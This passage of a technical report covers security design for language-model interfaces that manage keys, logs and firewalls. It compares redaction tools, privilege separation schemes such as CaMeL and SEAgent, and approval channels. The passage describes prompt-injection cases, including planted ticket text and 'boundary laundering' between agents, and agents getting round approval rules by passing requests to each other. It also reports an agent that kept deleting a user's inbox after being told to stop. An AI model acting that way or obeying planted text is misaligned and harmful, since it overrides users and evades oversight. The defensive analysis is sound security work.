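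Some organisations also require several people to approve a deletion. If any three of five key holders must agree, one stolen account can't delete the key, and two holders can be on holiday without blocking the work. But if three holders are unreachable, the organisation can't delete the key. Each holder should see when programs last used the key and what it protects, or the second and third holders may only repeat the first one's mistake.

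Agents shouldn't count towards the three. ASD's ACSC suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, with a person added when the stakes are high. Jing quotes an industry analysis that is more sceptical, because agents can get around the ban on approving their own requests by passing them to one another. The objection seems right for keys. Two agents that run the same model and read the same planted text are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little.

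### How much redaction misses

Redaction software removes secrets from log lines before the model reads them. Most of it looks for patterns, such as a known prefix followed by 40 letters and digits. This works for secrets with a fixed format but misses those that appear in a form the software's developer didn't foresee.

Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, changed the text around artificial credentials and tested whether three scanners still found them. Gitleaks 8.21.2, a widely used scanner, missed six of the nine kinds of credential it normally detects when certain characters came right after them. It failed on 8 of the 16 characters tested, including the comma and the ampersand. Web addresses use the ampersand to separate values, so a token in the middle of an address could go undetected. Mishra's own scanner missed keys for an email service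 that ended in a hyphen, about one in 64. Her first attempt at a fix broke cases that had previously worked.

Mishra tested source code, not logs, and newer versions may have fixed these faults. But logs also contain web addresses, and an organisation would not notice such a fault until someone tested for it.

In *SDLog*, Aghili, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 41 patterns from research papers and companies on 32,000 log lines from 16 systems. The table shows the pattern with the best overall score for each kind of information.

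| Information | Share found | Share of matches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 99.2% | 91.4% |
| Network (IP) addresses | 85.1% | 92.1% |
| Usernames | 72.0% | 35.2% |
| ID numbers | 23.5% | 99.8% |

The patterns did well on information with a strict format but badly on usernames and ID numbers, which can look like ordinary words and numbers. Aghili and colleagues instead trained a small language model to recognise sensitive words from their context. After training on 100 examples from the system in question, the model found 99.5 per cent of the sensitive words. These tests covered identifiers, not passwords, so they don't show how many passwords would go undetected.

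Even a tool that catches 99.5 per cent of secrets may not be enough. If a day's logs contained 2,000 working passwords and tokens, the tool would miss ten, and an intruder could use any one of them to get in.

Stronger redaction can make the text useless. Xia and Park gave four models 200 tasks that depended on details such as file paths. The models completed 93.5 to 100 per cent of the tasks with the original text, but only 2.5 per cent when generic labels replaced every sensitive value. Labels that named the type of value raised this to 20.5 to 38.5 per cent. In a separate test, redaction with these labels leaked 23.5 per cent of 852 planted credentials, because some were split up or embedded in other text.

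Xia and Park's own system replaces each secret with an invented value in the same format and restores the real one only when a local tool needs it. In tests on artificial transcripts, it leaked none of the planted credentials, and the models completed 89.5 to 100 per cent of the tasks. Xia and Park don't claim that the system finds every secret.

Another approach analyzes the program that writes the log. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Redaction of Diagnosis Data through Source Code Analysis*, trace which logging instructions output data from sensitive sources. A password then counts as sensitive because of where it came from, whatever it looks like. The method requires the source code, which customers often don't have for commercial products.

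### Searching logs without reading them

The model can answer many questions without reading the log lines. With a fixed query, it chooses a service, a period and a type of event from lists, and ordinary software returns only a count. For example, it can find out how many log-ins failed on the mail server in the last hour without seeing any secrets. Because no log text reaches the model, an outsider can't pass it instructions through the result, though they can still raise the count by causing failures.

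Letting a model count matching log lines is safe only if the list of permitted search terms is fixed. If the model can count lines containing any text, a series of queries can reveal a password one character at a time. Very small counts may also identify a person, for example if only one employee was working that night.

When counts aren't enough, the interface can read redacted lines from logs for which someone has measured how often redaction misses secrets. It should not read raw lines, but it can give the administrator a link to the relevant ones, which she opens in an ordinary log viewer. This takes her some time, and the model doesn't see details it might have used.

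Shortening the period for which a system keeps its logs from a year to a day deletes almost all of the logs, so the interface should have no tool for changing the period. It can propose a longer period, but this uses more storage and may keep personal data for longer than the law permits.

### Who may write the record

An agent should not have write access to the logs that record its actions. If it did, a wrong command or an instruction planted by an attacker could cause damage and also erase the evidence. The model's account of its work can't replace these logs, since it may omit or misstate what happened. The policy gate and the tools should write the logs to a place where the agent's credentials don't work.

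ASD's ACSC likewise recommends isolating agents so that they can't write to logs. But it would let an agent request a log's deletion if a person must approve the request first, which amounts to the propose level. The closed level seems better. Systems can already delete old logs automatically under fixed rules, so the main reason to delete one by hand is to remove a leaked secret. An administrator can do that directly, leaving a record of who removed what.

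A record that nobody can alter may still be incomplete. Jing recorded each decision in an append-only file outside the agent's reach. When two programs wrote to the file at the same time, 9.66 per cent of the entries disappeared without an error message, and with eight programs, 31.32 per cent did. An organisation should therefore test its logging under heavy load and compare the number of actions with the number of entries.

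### Finding a failing service without seeing its token

Suppose customers report that they can't pay their water bills online, and an administrator asks the model, "Why are payments failing?" The model runs a fixed query that counts errors by service over the past hour. The payment service had 4,112 errors, compared with about 20 in a typical hour, and the other services look normal.

A second query counts those errors by type. Nearly all are refused log-ins at the bank's payment system, and they began at 9:00. The model then queries the key store for the payment token's history. The key store returns only version numbers and times, which show that version 8 replaced version 7 at 8:58. The payment service reports that it is still using version 7.

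The model can now trace the fault to a scheduled rotation that cancelled the old token without checking that the service had loaded the new one. The interface is allowed to restart the virtual machine that runs the payment service, so the model restarts it, and the service loads version 8. Ten minutes later, a count shows three errors since the restart.

Neither version of the token entered the conversation. The raw log would have exposed at least the old one, because the payment service records the full web address of each failed request, including the token, which sits in the middle and is followed by an ampersand. A redaction tool with the gap Mishra found might have missed it. The old token no longer worked, but a log of some other fault would have contained a working one.

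The fixed queries worked because someone had already defined "refused log-in" as a type of error. A new kind of fault would have appeared under "other", and the administrator would have had to read the lines herself.

### Suggested levels

These levels are judgements on the same basis as those for hypervisors and firewalls.

| Operation | Highest level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| List keys and their last use | Read | Shows names and dates, not secrets |
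| Read a secret's value | Closed | Nobody can undo the disclosure |
| Call an approved service through a broker | Execute within fixed limits | The model never sees the credential, and the broker restricts the calls |
| Sign a file | Propose, with approval tied to the exact file | A genuine signature makes a harmful file look trustworthy |
| Decrypt data | Propose, with the result sent to another program | Hiding the key doesn't hide the data |
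| Rotate a secret | Execute within fixed limits | Delay after a leak is costly, and a tested job can do the work |
| Create a key | Propose | Data may come to depend on it |
| Grant access to a key | Propose, with an end date, and never for the interface itself | Revoking access doesn't undo its use |
| Export a key | Closed | The copy escapes the key service's controls |
| Disable a key | Propose | Reversible, but can stop many programs at once |
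| Delete a key | Closed, with several people approving elsewhere | Can make all the data it protects unreadable |
| Count log events | Read, through fixed queries | Returns numbers, not log text |
| Read redacted log lines | Read, where someone has measured the misses | Some secrets may get through |
| Read raw log lines | Closed | May disclose working credentials |
| Keep logs for longer | Propose | Uses storage and may retain personal data too long |
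| Keep logs for less time | Closed | Deletes older records |
| Delete or edit logs | Closed | Removes evidence, including evidence of the agent's own actions |

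## How does privilege separation limit what the model can do?

An organisation that bars a language-model interface from performing an operation, or lets it only propose the operation, needs a way to enforce that limit even after the model has followed a planted instruction. Programmers faced much the same problem before language models existed, with programs that accept data from strangers and also need powerful permissions.

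### A large program that has to ask a small one

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over the internet. Its server accepts data from anyone who connects, but it needs the highest privileges on the machine to check passwords and open sessions. When one process both read network data and performed these privileged tasks, a stranger who exploited a programming error in the code that read the data could take over the computer.

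*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting the server into two processes. A large process without privileges handles all the network traffic. Until someone has logged in, it can't open files or read the password database. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to a small process called the monitor, which checks the request, performs the operation and returns the result.

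The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, and the list changes as the login proceeds. At first the large process may make only two requests, both needed to set up encryption, and each only once. Next it may request a username check, and only after that a password check. The monitor shuts down if it receives any other request. It never releases the server's private key. Instead, the large process sends the monitor a digest and gets back a signature, much as the water company's interface does with its key service.

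After the split, about two thirds of OpenSSH's code, including outside libraries, ran without privileges. If programming errors are spread evenly, two thirds of future errors would give an intruder no extra privileges. The split also confined the damage from several known flaws, including one in an outside compression library that no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds, up from 0.767.

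An intruder who takes over the large process can still overload the machine or connect to other computers on the local network. They can also send malformed requests to look for an error in the monitor, so the monitor's interface needs careful review. After a user logs in, the large process has all of that user's permissions, and so does an intruder who controls it.

### Dividing the work around a model

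A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that these parts, such as an operating system's core or a protection built into a processor, traditionally behave predictably. A model that decides which operations to permit becomes part of this base, although it can give different outputs for the same input and nobody can prove that it will always enforce a rule. The model belongs on the unprivileged side, like OpenSSH's large process.

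A full separation around a model has five roles.

| Role | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Tickets, logs and other outside text | Fill in a fixed form, such as a machine name |
| Planner | The administrator's request and the tool descriptions | Propose operations |
| Policy gate | A proposed operation and the rules | Allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person |
| Executor | Operations that have passed the gate | Use the credential |
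| Auditor | The record of proposals, decisions and results | Report problems |

The reader and the planner are language models, while the gate and the executor are ordinary software. Suppose an administrator types, "Restart the machine in ticket 512." The planner proposes having the reader find the machine's name and then restarting that machine. The reader returns "web-2". The gate checks that the interface is allowed to restart web-2 and hasn't done so in the past hour, and the executor sends the request to the hypervisor with the credential attached. If the ticket also contains an order to turn off logging, the reader may well try to follow it, but it has no tools and can return only a machine name.

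This arrangement combines privilege separation with separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes a sensitive operation may not also approve it. An organisation can have either without the other. For example, a single model behind a policy gate can't approve its own proposals, but it still reads the tickets, so a stranger who writes one can influence anything it proposes.

The survey covered by Help Net Security recommends a similar "propose-commit split" for infrastructure. The model drafts a change, and a gate that it can't bypass decides whether to apply it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes building the split into a layer above the operating system. The design refuses a request by default if the rules conflict or the system can't classify the request. Before an agent can use a tool, someone must declare the tool's inputs, side effects and limits.

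The design is conceptual. Sharma and Shah concede that some rules depend on judgements that only fallible software can make, such as whether a document is sensitive. If the software judges wrongly, the gate still enforces the result.

### Structured requests and shell text

Many agents act by writing text for a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The same deletion can be written in many ways, so a gate that searches for forbidden words will miss some deletions. It may also block harmless commands that contain those words. To judge commands reliably, the gate would have to interpret them exactly as the shell does.

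A structured request avoids this problem by naming an operation from a closed list, identifying the target in full and giving each remaining detail in a fixed format. For example, the operation might be "restart guest", the target "machine 14" and the delay "0 minutes". The gate can check each field against its rules and reject a request with an unknown operation or a missing field.

Jing tested a gate that accepted only structured requests, and 4 of the 18 usable attacks in that form (22.2 per cent) got past it. With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly lie between 9 and 45 per cent.

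Requests also need a clear meaning when the gate checks them. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. Rules about clicks make little sense, because the same click might open a help page or delete a machine. The ceLLMate system therefore checks the messages that the browser sends to the website, which show what the agent is doing. An agent that operates a firewall through its web console has the same problem. It's usually better to connect the agent to the firewall's management API, where adding a rule is already a distinct request.

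### Approvals for one exact action

An approval for a script, like one for a signed update, must cover the exact file. To enforce this, Jing's gate records a digest of the file when it decides, and the executor computes the digest again just before running the file. If the two digests differ, the executor does not run the file.

The system blocked 19 of 31 attempts to tamper with approvals without the executor's check, and 28 with it. In a test with real files, two of seven altered scripts deleted a decoy before Jing fixed the system. None of the altered scripts ran after the fix.

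Each approval can be used only once. The executor itself records which approvals it has used, so a failure elsewhere in the system can't leave a used approval valid. A request that nobody answers within a fixed time counts as refused.

A script can have different effects later even if its bytes haven't changed. For example, a script that deletes "all snapshots older than 30 days" will have the same digest next week but delete different snapshots. Having the approval expire quickly reduces this risk, and listing each snapshot by its identifier in the script avoids it.

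### Keeping outside text away from the planner

The split between a reader and a planner goes back to 2023, when Simon Willison described the Dual LLM pattern. In this pattern, a privileged model receives only trusted instructions and chooses the actions, while a quarantined model with no tools processes outside text.

Privilege separation protects the control flow, meaning which operations run and in what order, but not the data that passes between them. Suppose an administrator types, "Block the address in the newest ticket." Text planted in the ticket can't add an operation, but it can make the quarantined model return the address of the company that processes the organisation's card payments. The planner then blocks that address, even though its plan was reasonable.

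Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) tries to close this gap. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the administrator's request into a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. It does this before any outside text arrives.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and passes outside text to the quarantined model.
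3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from other values keeps track of where they came from.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

For the blocking request, the program fetches the ticket, has the quarantined model extract an address, and blocks that address. The blocking policy could reject any address that came from a ticket. This would stop the attack, but it would also stop the administrator's legitimate request unless a person confirmed the address.

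Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that outside text can't make the agent take a step that isn't already in its program (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The interpreter enforces this guarantee, so it holds even if the quarantined model follows every planted instruction. But outside text can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, if the program isolates a machine when a ticket reports an attack and closes the ticket otherwise, whoever wrote the ticket decides which happens.

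The guarantee also assumes that the administrator's request is trustworthy, so it doesn't cover hostile text that they paste into it. Protecting the data requires someone to write suitable policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies, so their results measure only how well it protects the control flow.

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stops nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as email, banking and travel, with comparable performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegated work to four others. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

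One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before receiving it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the output format of every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well. A hypervisor's list of machines has a predictable format, but log messages often don't. Diagnosing a fault is also hard to plan in advance, because each finding affects what to look at next. CaMeL therefore seems better suited to routine changes than to open-ended investigation.

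### What CaMeL's successors add

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the others, one read a database and one sent messages. A user asked the agents to summarize the job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

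The coordinating agent and the database agent followed their programs. The coordinating agent then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the instruction and added the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering." Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction, and the receiving planner never reads the data.

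They compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks per model for each design.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
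| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for nearly all the improvement, because the newer ones resisted most of these attacks without help. GPT-5.5 may still need CaMeL despite its zero because, as Peters-Gill and colleagues note, the benchmark may lack the stronger attacks that have succeeded against other frontier models. The argument for CaMeL rests less on these averages than on its guarantee, which holds however persuasive the planted text is. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

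CaMeL's policies are also limited because they check one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give two rules from security operations that this approach handles poorly. The first requires approval from the incident-response team to isolate a machine. CaMeL might run a long, resource-intensive analysis and detect only at the final step that the plan did not include a request for approval. The second requires every incident ticket to be eventually resolved or escalated. Checking a single call cannot detect a violation of this rule, because the violation is an action that never happens.

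CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of its possible paths, then uses a model checker to search the map for a path that breaks a rule. If there is one, CaMeLoT sends the planner a description of the path and a request for a corrected program.

CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies that Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce. Most of the rest depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can read a shared file. CaMeLoT also rejected seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules for this test to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result confirms that CaMeL has this gap but doesn't show how often it matters.

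In a related test, the user's typed request included an instruction to skip the approval because time was short and a colleague had already voiced suspicions by phone. The model's plan broke the rules, and CaMeLoT rejected it. This kind of check therefore also helps when an administrator is in a hurry. However, CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked the same 17 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks that involved no attacks.

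*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a graphical interface. The planner writes a full program, including its branches, before the agent takes its first screenshot. A quarantined model then answers questions about what is on the screen, and a separate check ends the run if it detects an attack.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of Python because some of its features make it hard to predict how information moves through a program. It recommends building the labels into the programming language, so that software can find forbidden flows before the program runs.

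### Mandatory access control

CaMeL needs a new program for every request, whereas mandatory access control relies on standing rules. On most computers, a file's owner decides who may read it. Under mandatory access control, the organisation sets rules that neither users nor programs can override.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that applies privilege separation to agents. Every agent, tool and database has fixed labels. SEAgent tracks how information moves between them and checks each path against a set of rules to decide whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. An organisation could use such a rule to require a person's consent for any firewall change that results from information in a log that outsiders can write to.

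Tracking a request's whole path helps when one agent gets another to misuse its permissions, which is a form of the confused deputy problem. Suppose an agent that may only read tickets asks a second agent, which may open ports, to open one. If the firewall checks only the second agent's permission, it will allow the request. SEAgent can also check where the request came from.

Ji, Wu and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's request. They admit that this minimum is often unknown in advance, so fixed labels can only approximate it. Most fault-finding begins with reading logs, so a rule that blocked every change after that would be too broad and leave the interface little useful work.

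Ji, Wu and colleagues report that none of the benchmark attacks succeeded against SEAgent, and that it completed tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. Published defences have often failed against adaptive attackers, so the zero success rate needs independent testing. SEAgent is also designed on the assumption that agents exceed their privileges only when an attacker prompts them to. It is therefore not meant to prevent accidents like the PocketOS deletion, though a suitable rule might have stopped that one.

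### How much does each layer contribute?

In a September 2026 preprint, Jing measures several layers separately. The system has a planner, a gate, an executor and an auditor, but no separate reader. It was inspired by imperial China, where one department drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. Jing assumes that the attacker may control everything the agent sends to the gate, but can't change the gate, its rules or the log.

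The 313 test cases consist of 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a dangerous operation past the rules, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing rule file. Five of the 122 attempts could never have run, so the attack success rates cover the other 117.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
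| Gate that searches command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full architecture with a check of file contents | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The check of file contents made no difference here because it guards against altered files, and these attacks didn't alter any. The sandbox, which limits the files a program can change, stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past the other layers. It acts when the program tries to change a file, so it doesn't need to recognise a dangerous command.

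A sandbox on the agent's computer can't limit what a remote firewall or hypervisor does after receiving a valid request. The nearest equivalent is a credential with narrow permissions, which the remote system enforces. Sandboxes also have trouble preventing misuse of the channels they permit. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where a planted instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Checking where the data came from can help prevent this.

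The sandbox caused all the refusals of normal tasks. It appeared to refuse 11 of the 54, but five of those were read-only operations that Jing's simulation had misclassified as changes. The other six occurred mainly because the gate and the sandbox had different boundaries. For example, the gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox did not. An organisation could avoid many such refusals by giving both layers the same boundaries.

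### How far can these figures be trusted?

The 7.7 per cent comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real software. Of the 66 that gave a usable result for the sandbox, five took effect, or 7.6 per cent. The close match is largely a coincidence, because the simulation had predicted 3.0 per cent for those 66. It had also predicted that five of the full 94 would take effect, but none of those were among the five that did.

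Three of the five successful attacks deleted files inside the agent's workspace, and stray files left by the agent made another result unreliable. The remaining attack escaped the sandbox and deleted a decoy file outside the workspace without producing any warning. Jing had wrongly assumed that a sandbox that blocks writing to a location also blocks deleting there. While preparing a comparison without the sandbox, Jing found that two attacks had reached the live installation and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

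The completed comparison is stronger evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran 88 attacks with and without it. Removing it let 45 previously refused attacks run, and no attack that ran with the sandbox was refused without it.

Jing worked alone and used a single Windows computer, so the size of each effect may be quite different on another system. The table also counts a request for a person's approval as if the operation had run, so an attentive approver might stop some of the attacks listed as successful.

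This way of counting matters even more for Jing's comparison with models that have no gate. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were each prompted to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then judged 150 cases five times, answering whether the operation should run, go to a person for approval, or be refused. Jing reports that 89.8, 94.9 and 100 per cent of attempts to get round the rules succeeded against the three models, respectively.

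A model that followed its prompt and asked for approval scored the same as one that ran the dangerous operation. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in 32.7 per cent of its answers across all kinds of case and never refused, so its 100 per cent score may include many attacks that a person could have stopped. The scoring also hides the burden of unnecessary questions. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash asked for confirmation in 62.7 per cent of its answers about normal tasks, yet Jing's comparison lists none of those tasks as unexecuted.

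Jing's method is reasonable for an unattended agent that can approve its own requests, but it doesn't show how often these models would run a dangerous command with an administrator present. The models and the gate were also tested on different samples of cases. The models' inconsistency is a better argument against relying on a prompt. Even at the setting that minimises randomness, a model's five answers to the same case all agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

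The tests also found four faults in Jing's own system that no design review had caught. One was an undefined variable that made two kinds of structured request fail every time. The gate treated each failure as a refusal, so the fault made the system look stricter than it was. An organisation that tests only whether its gate stops attacks could easily miss such a fault.

### What separation does not catch

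A policy gate can't detect when a permitted operation is the wrong one. Suppose the interface may restart both web-1 and web-2, and the planner picks web-2 when the administrator meant web-1. CaMeL's labels show that the request came from a trusted person, the approval matches the exact operation, and the audit record shows an ordinary restart. Only limits on the operation, such as one restart an hour, contain the damage.

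The rules may also be wrong, and a gate will enforce a rule even if it relies on an outdated "test" label. Because an agent has no fixed set of tasks, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, someone has to write rules for requests nobody has made yet.

CaMeLoT can have a model derive these rules from the administrator's request. The model may only fill in one of ten templates, such as "B may happen only after A", and ordinary software rejects any rule that names an unknown tool. These restrictions prevent malformed rules, but the model can still misinterpret the request and produce a well-formed rule that doesn't match what the administrator wanted.

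Anyone who can edit the rules can permit any operation. Jing therefore stores digests of the gate and its rules outside the agent's reach, so that they reveal any later change to either. Changes to the rules need separation of duties as much as changes to a firewall do.

A strict gate can also block necessary work. Help Net Security describes attackers who fill an agent's reference documents with text that makes the agent refuse requests, which can stall the response to an incident. Privilege separation doesn't prevent this, so administrators need a way to act without the interface.

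Separation of duties also fails if agents can approve one another's requests, a risk that Jing did not test. The boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found suggests one way this could happen. If the approving agent treats the requesting agent's message as an instruction, text planted in that message can lead it to approve the operation.

An approver must be able to refuse a request for reasons that the requester can't influence. Ordinary software can do this for any rule that someone can state precisely. Other decisions need a person, who must receive the details through a channel that the model can't alter.

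## What does a separate, attended channel add?

In many language-model interfaces, the administrator confirms an operation in the same window where they requested it. The model writes "Shall I go ahead?", the administrator types "yes", and the operation runs. This catches some honest mistakes, but the "yes" is weak evidence of consent, because whoever controls the conversation can supply the answer, the description of the operation or the question itself.

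The answer to a confirmation request is the easiest part to fake. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's session can type "yes", and an open microphone may pick up the word from the next desk. A system can also mistake the administrator's own words for consent to something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that checks a coding agent's commands against what the user asked for. The classifier let through 17 per cent of 52 real commands that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark or approval as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

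The description is unreliable because the model writes it separately from the tool call. A model may write "I'll remove the unused rule" and then issue a call that deletes the rule keeping guests off the payroll server. This can happen without an attacker, because a model that has picked the wrong rule will usually repeat the mistake in its description.

The model also determines whether the user is asked at all. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

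### From the trusted path to the approval device

Computer users had a similar problem long before language models. A program could display an exact copy of the login screen and collect the passwords that people typed into it. The remedy was a trusted path, a connection that assures people they are dealing with the real security component. The US Department of Defense (1985) included it in a standard for evaluating secure computers, usually called the Orange Book. The standard's trusted-path requirement covers login and allows only the user to start communication over the path, whereas a fake login screen relies on appearing without the user's request.

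A secure attention key is one way to start a trusted path. The user presses a key combination that the core of the operating system detects and ordinary programs can't intercept. PLATO IV, an educational computer system of the 1970s, used Shift and Stop, and Windows NT later used Ctrl, Alt and Delete. Pressing the keys would bring up the real login screen, even if a program had displayed a perfect forgery.

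Windows later applied the idea to permission prompts. By default, it dims the desktop and shows the prompt on a separate one, where other programs can't simulate a click on "Allow". This separation matters again because some agents now operate a computer with mouse and keyboard and can click any approval button on a desktop they control.

A trusted path on the same computer fails if an intruder controls the operating system. Banks had to plan for this because malicious software on a customer's computer could show a small payment to the gas company while sending a large one elsewhere. Some gave customers a card reader, with its own screen and keypad, that produces a code for one payee and one amount. Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, also show a transaction on their own screen before signing it. A wallet that can't interpret a complicated transaction may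 show only a digest, and approving that digest is called blind signing.

A bad configuration change can cut off the connection an administrator needs to reverse it, so many network operators run an out-of-band management network, which reaches the equipment without using the network that carries ordinary traffic. An attended channel for a language-model interface needs this independence as well as a trustworthy display.

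### What the channel needs

The approver has to prove their identity with something the interface doesn't have, such as a key stored in the approval device together with a PIN. If the login for the conversation also opens the approval page, an intruder who steals the session gets access to both. By default, Windows lets an administrator approve a prompt with a click and no password, so anyone at the administrator's unlocked computer can approve it.

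Ordinary software should generate the display from the operation itself. Sharma and Shah exclude text-summarising software, along with language models, from the trusted computing base because an attacker may influence its output. On the same principle, Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward a bad decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of commands that went beyond what the user wanted. People can also be swayed, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's warning about attacks that show human reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

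Showing the raw command isn't enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command without its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. For a firewall rule, the display should name the server and list the traffic the rule would newly allow. The names should come from records that outsiders can't write to, since a visitor's laptop could otherwise appear as "finance-backup".

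The system must run exactly the action the approver saw. Sharma and Shah express this as a deterministic mapping from the approved action to its effect, so the same approval always produces the same operation. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer whose agent did something different from what the developer thought they had approved. Jing's single-use approvals, each tied to a digest of the exact request, are one way to prevent this. The Unix command sudo, which grants temporary administrator rights, shows the risk of a looser arrangement. A password entry commonly stays valid for about five minutes, during which other programs in the same terminal can use those rights.

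A person also has to be present when the request arrives. In 80 of the 290 file-damage reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, accepting the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

As in Jing's system, a request that nobody answers should count as refused, and so should one that can't reach the approver. If a broken channel counted as permission, an attacker could get an operation approved by cutting the connection. This rule also stops legitimate work when the channel fails, so the channel has to keep working even when the systems it controls fail.

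### Confirming a proposal or issuing the command

When an administrator confirms a proposal, the model has already chosen the operation, target and time, and she only has to recognise a mistake. If she issues the command at the firewall's own console instead, she has to choose all three herself, and text planted in the conversation can't change what she enters.

Some platforms let operators edit a model's proposed action before it runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes two modes in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one in which a user confirms the action and another that returns control to the operator, who can change details or add context. Returning control helps when the proposal is nearly right, but the operator still starts from the model's proposal, and an operator who changes nothing has only confirmed it.

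The same can happen at a console if the administrator copies a command from the conversation and pastes it in. She has then confirmed the model's proposal, only more slowly. Issuing the command herself helps only if she takes the machine name and address from another source, such as the company's inventory.

People also make mistakes when they issue commands without a model. In April 2026, for example, a Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume without using an agent. Issuing the command by hand therefore makes most sense where a deceived model would be much more dangerous than a careless administrator, and where the operation is rare enough that the extra minutes don't matter.

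### Opening a firewall port

Suppose an administrator at the water company says, "Open port 8443 on the billing server for the pump contractor until six on Friday."

1. The recogniser produces a transcript, and the model turns it into a structured request with the contractor's address, the server, the port and the end time.
2. The policy gate checks that the request names one source, one destination and one port, and that it has an end date. It then refers the request to a person, because opening an inbound port is at the propose level.
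3. The approval service, which is ordinary software on a separate machine, looks up the address and the server in the company's records. The administrator's approval device shows: "Allow 203.0.113.40 (Harbour Pumps) to reach billing-2 (live billing server) on port 8443 until Friday 18:00."
4. She reads this, enters her PIN and approves. The device signs an approval for this one request with a key that the interface can't use.
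5. The executor checks that the approval matches the request and adds the rule. The device then shows the firewall's own report of the new rule.

Now suppose the administrator says only, "Open the port for the contractor." The model finds an old request in its records and drafts a rule opening port 22, used for remote logins, on the gateway that controls the pumps. The gate rejects the draft because it has no end date. The model adds the contract's end date, five months away, and the gate accepts the request because it is now complete. The device shows the wrong server, the wrong port and a date in March, so the administrator can notice the error if she reads the request. If she taps "approve" out of habit, the port on the pumps' gateway stays open until March.

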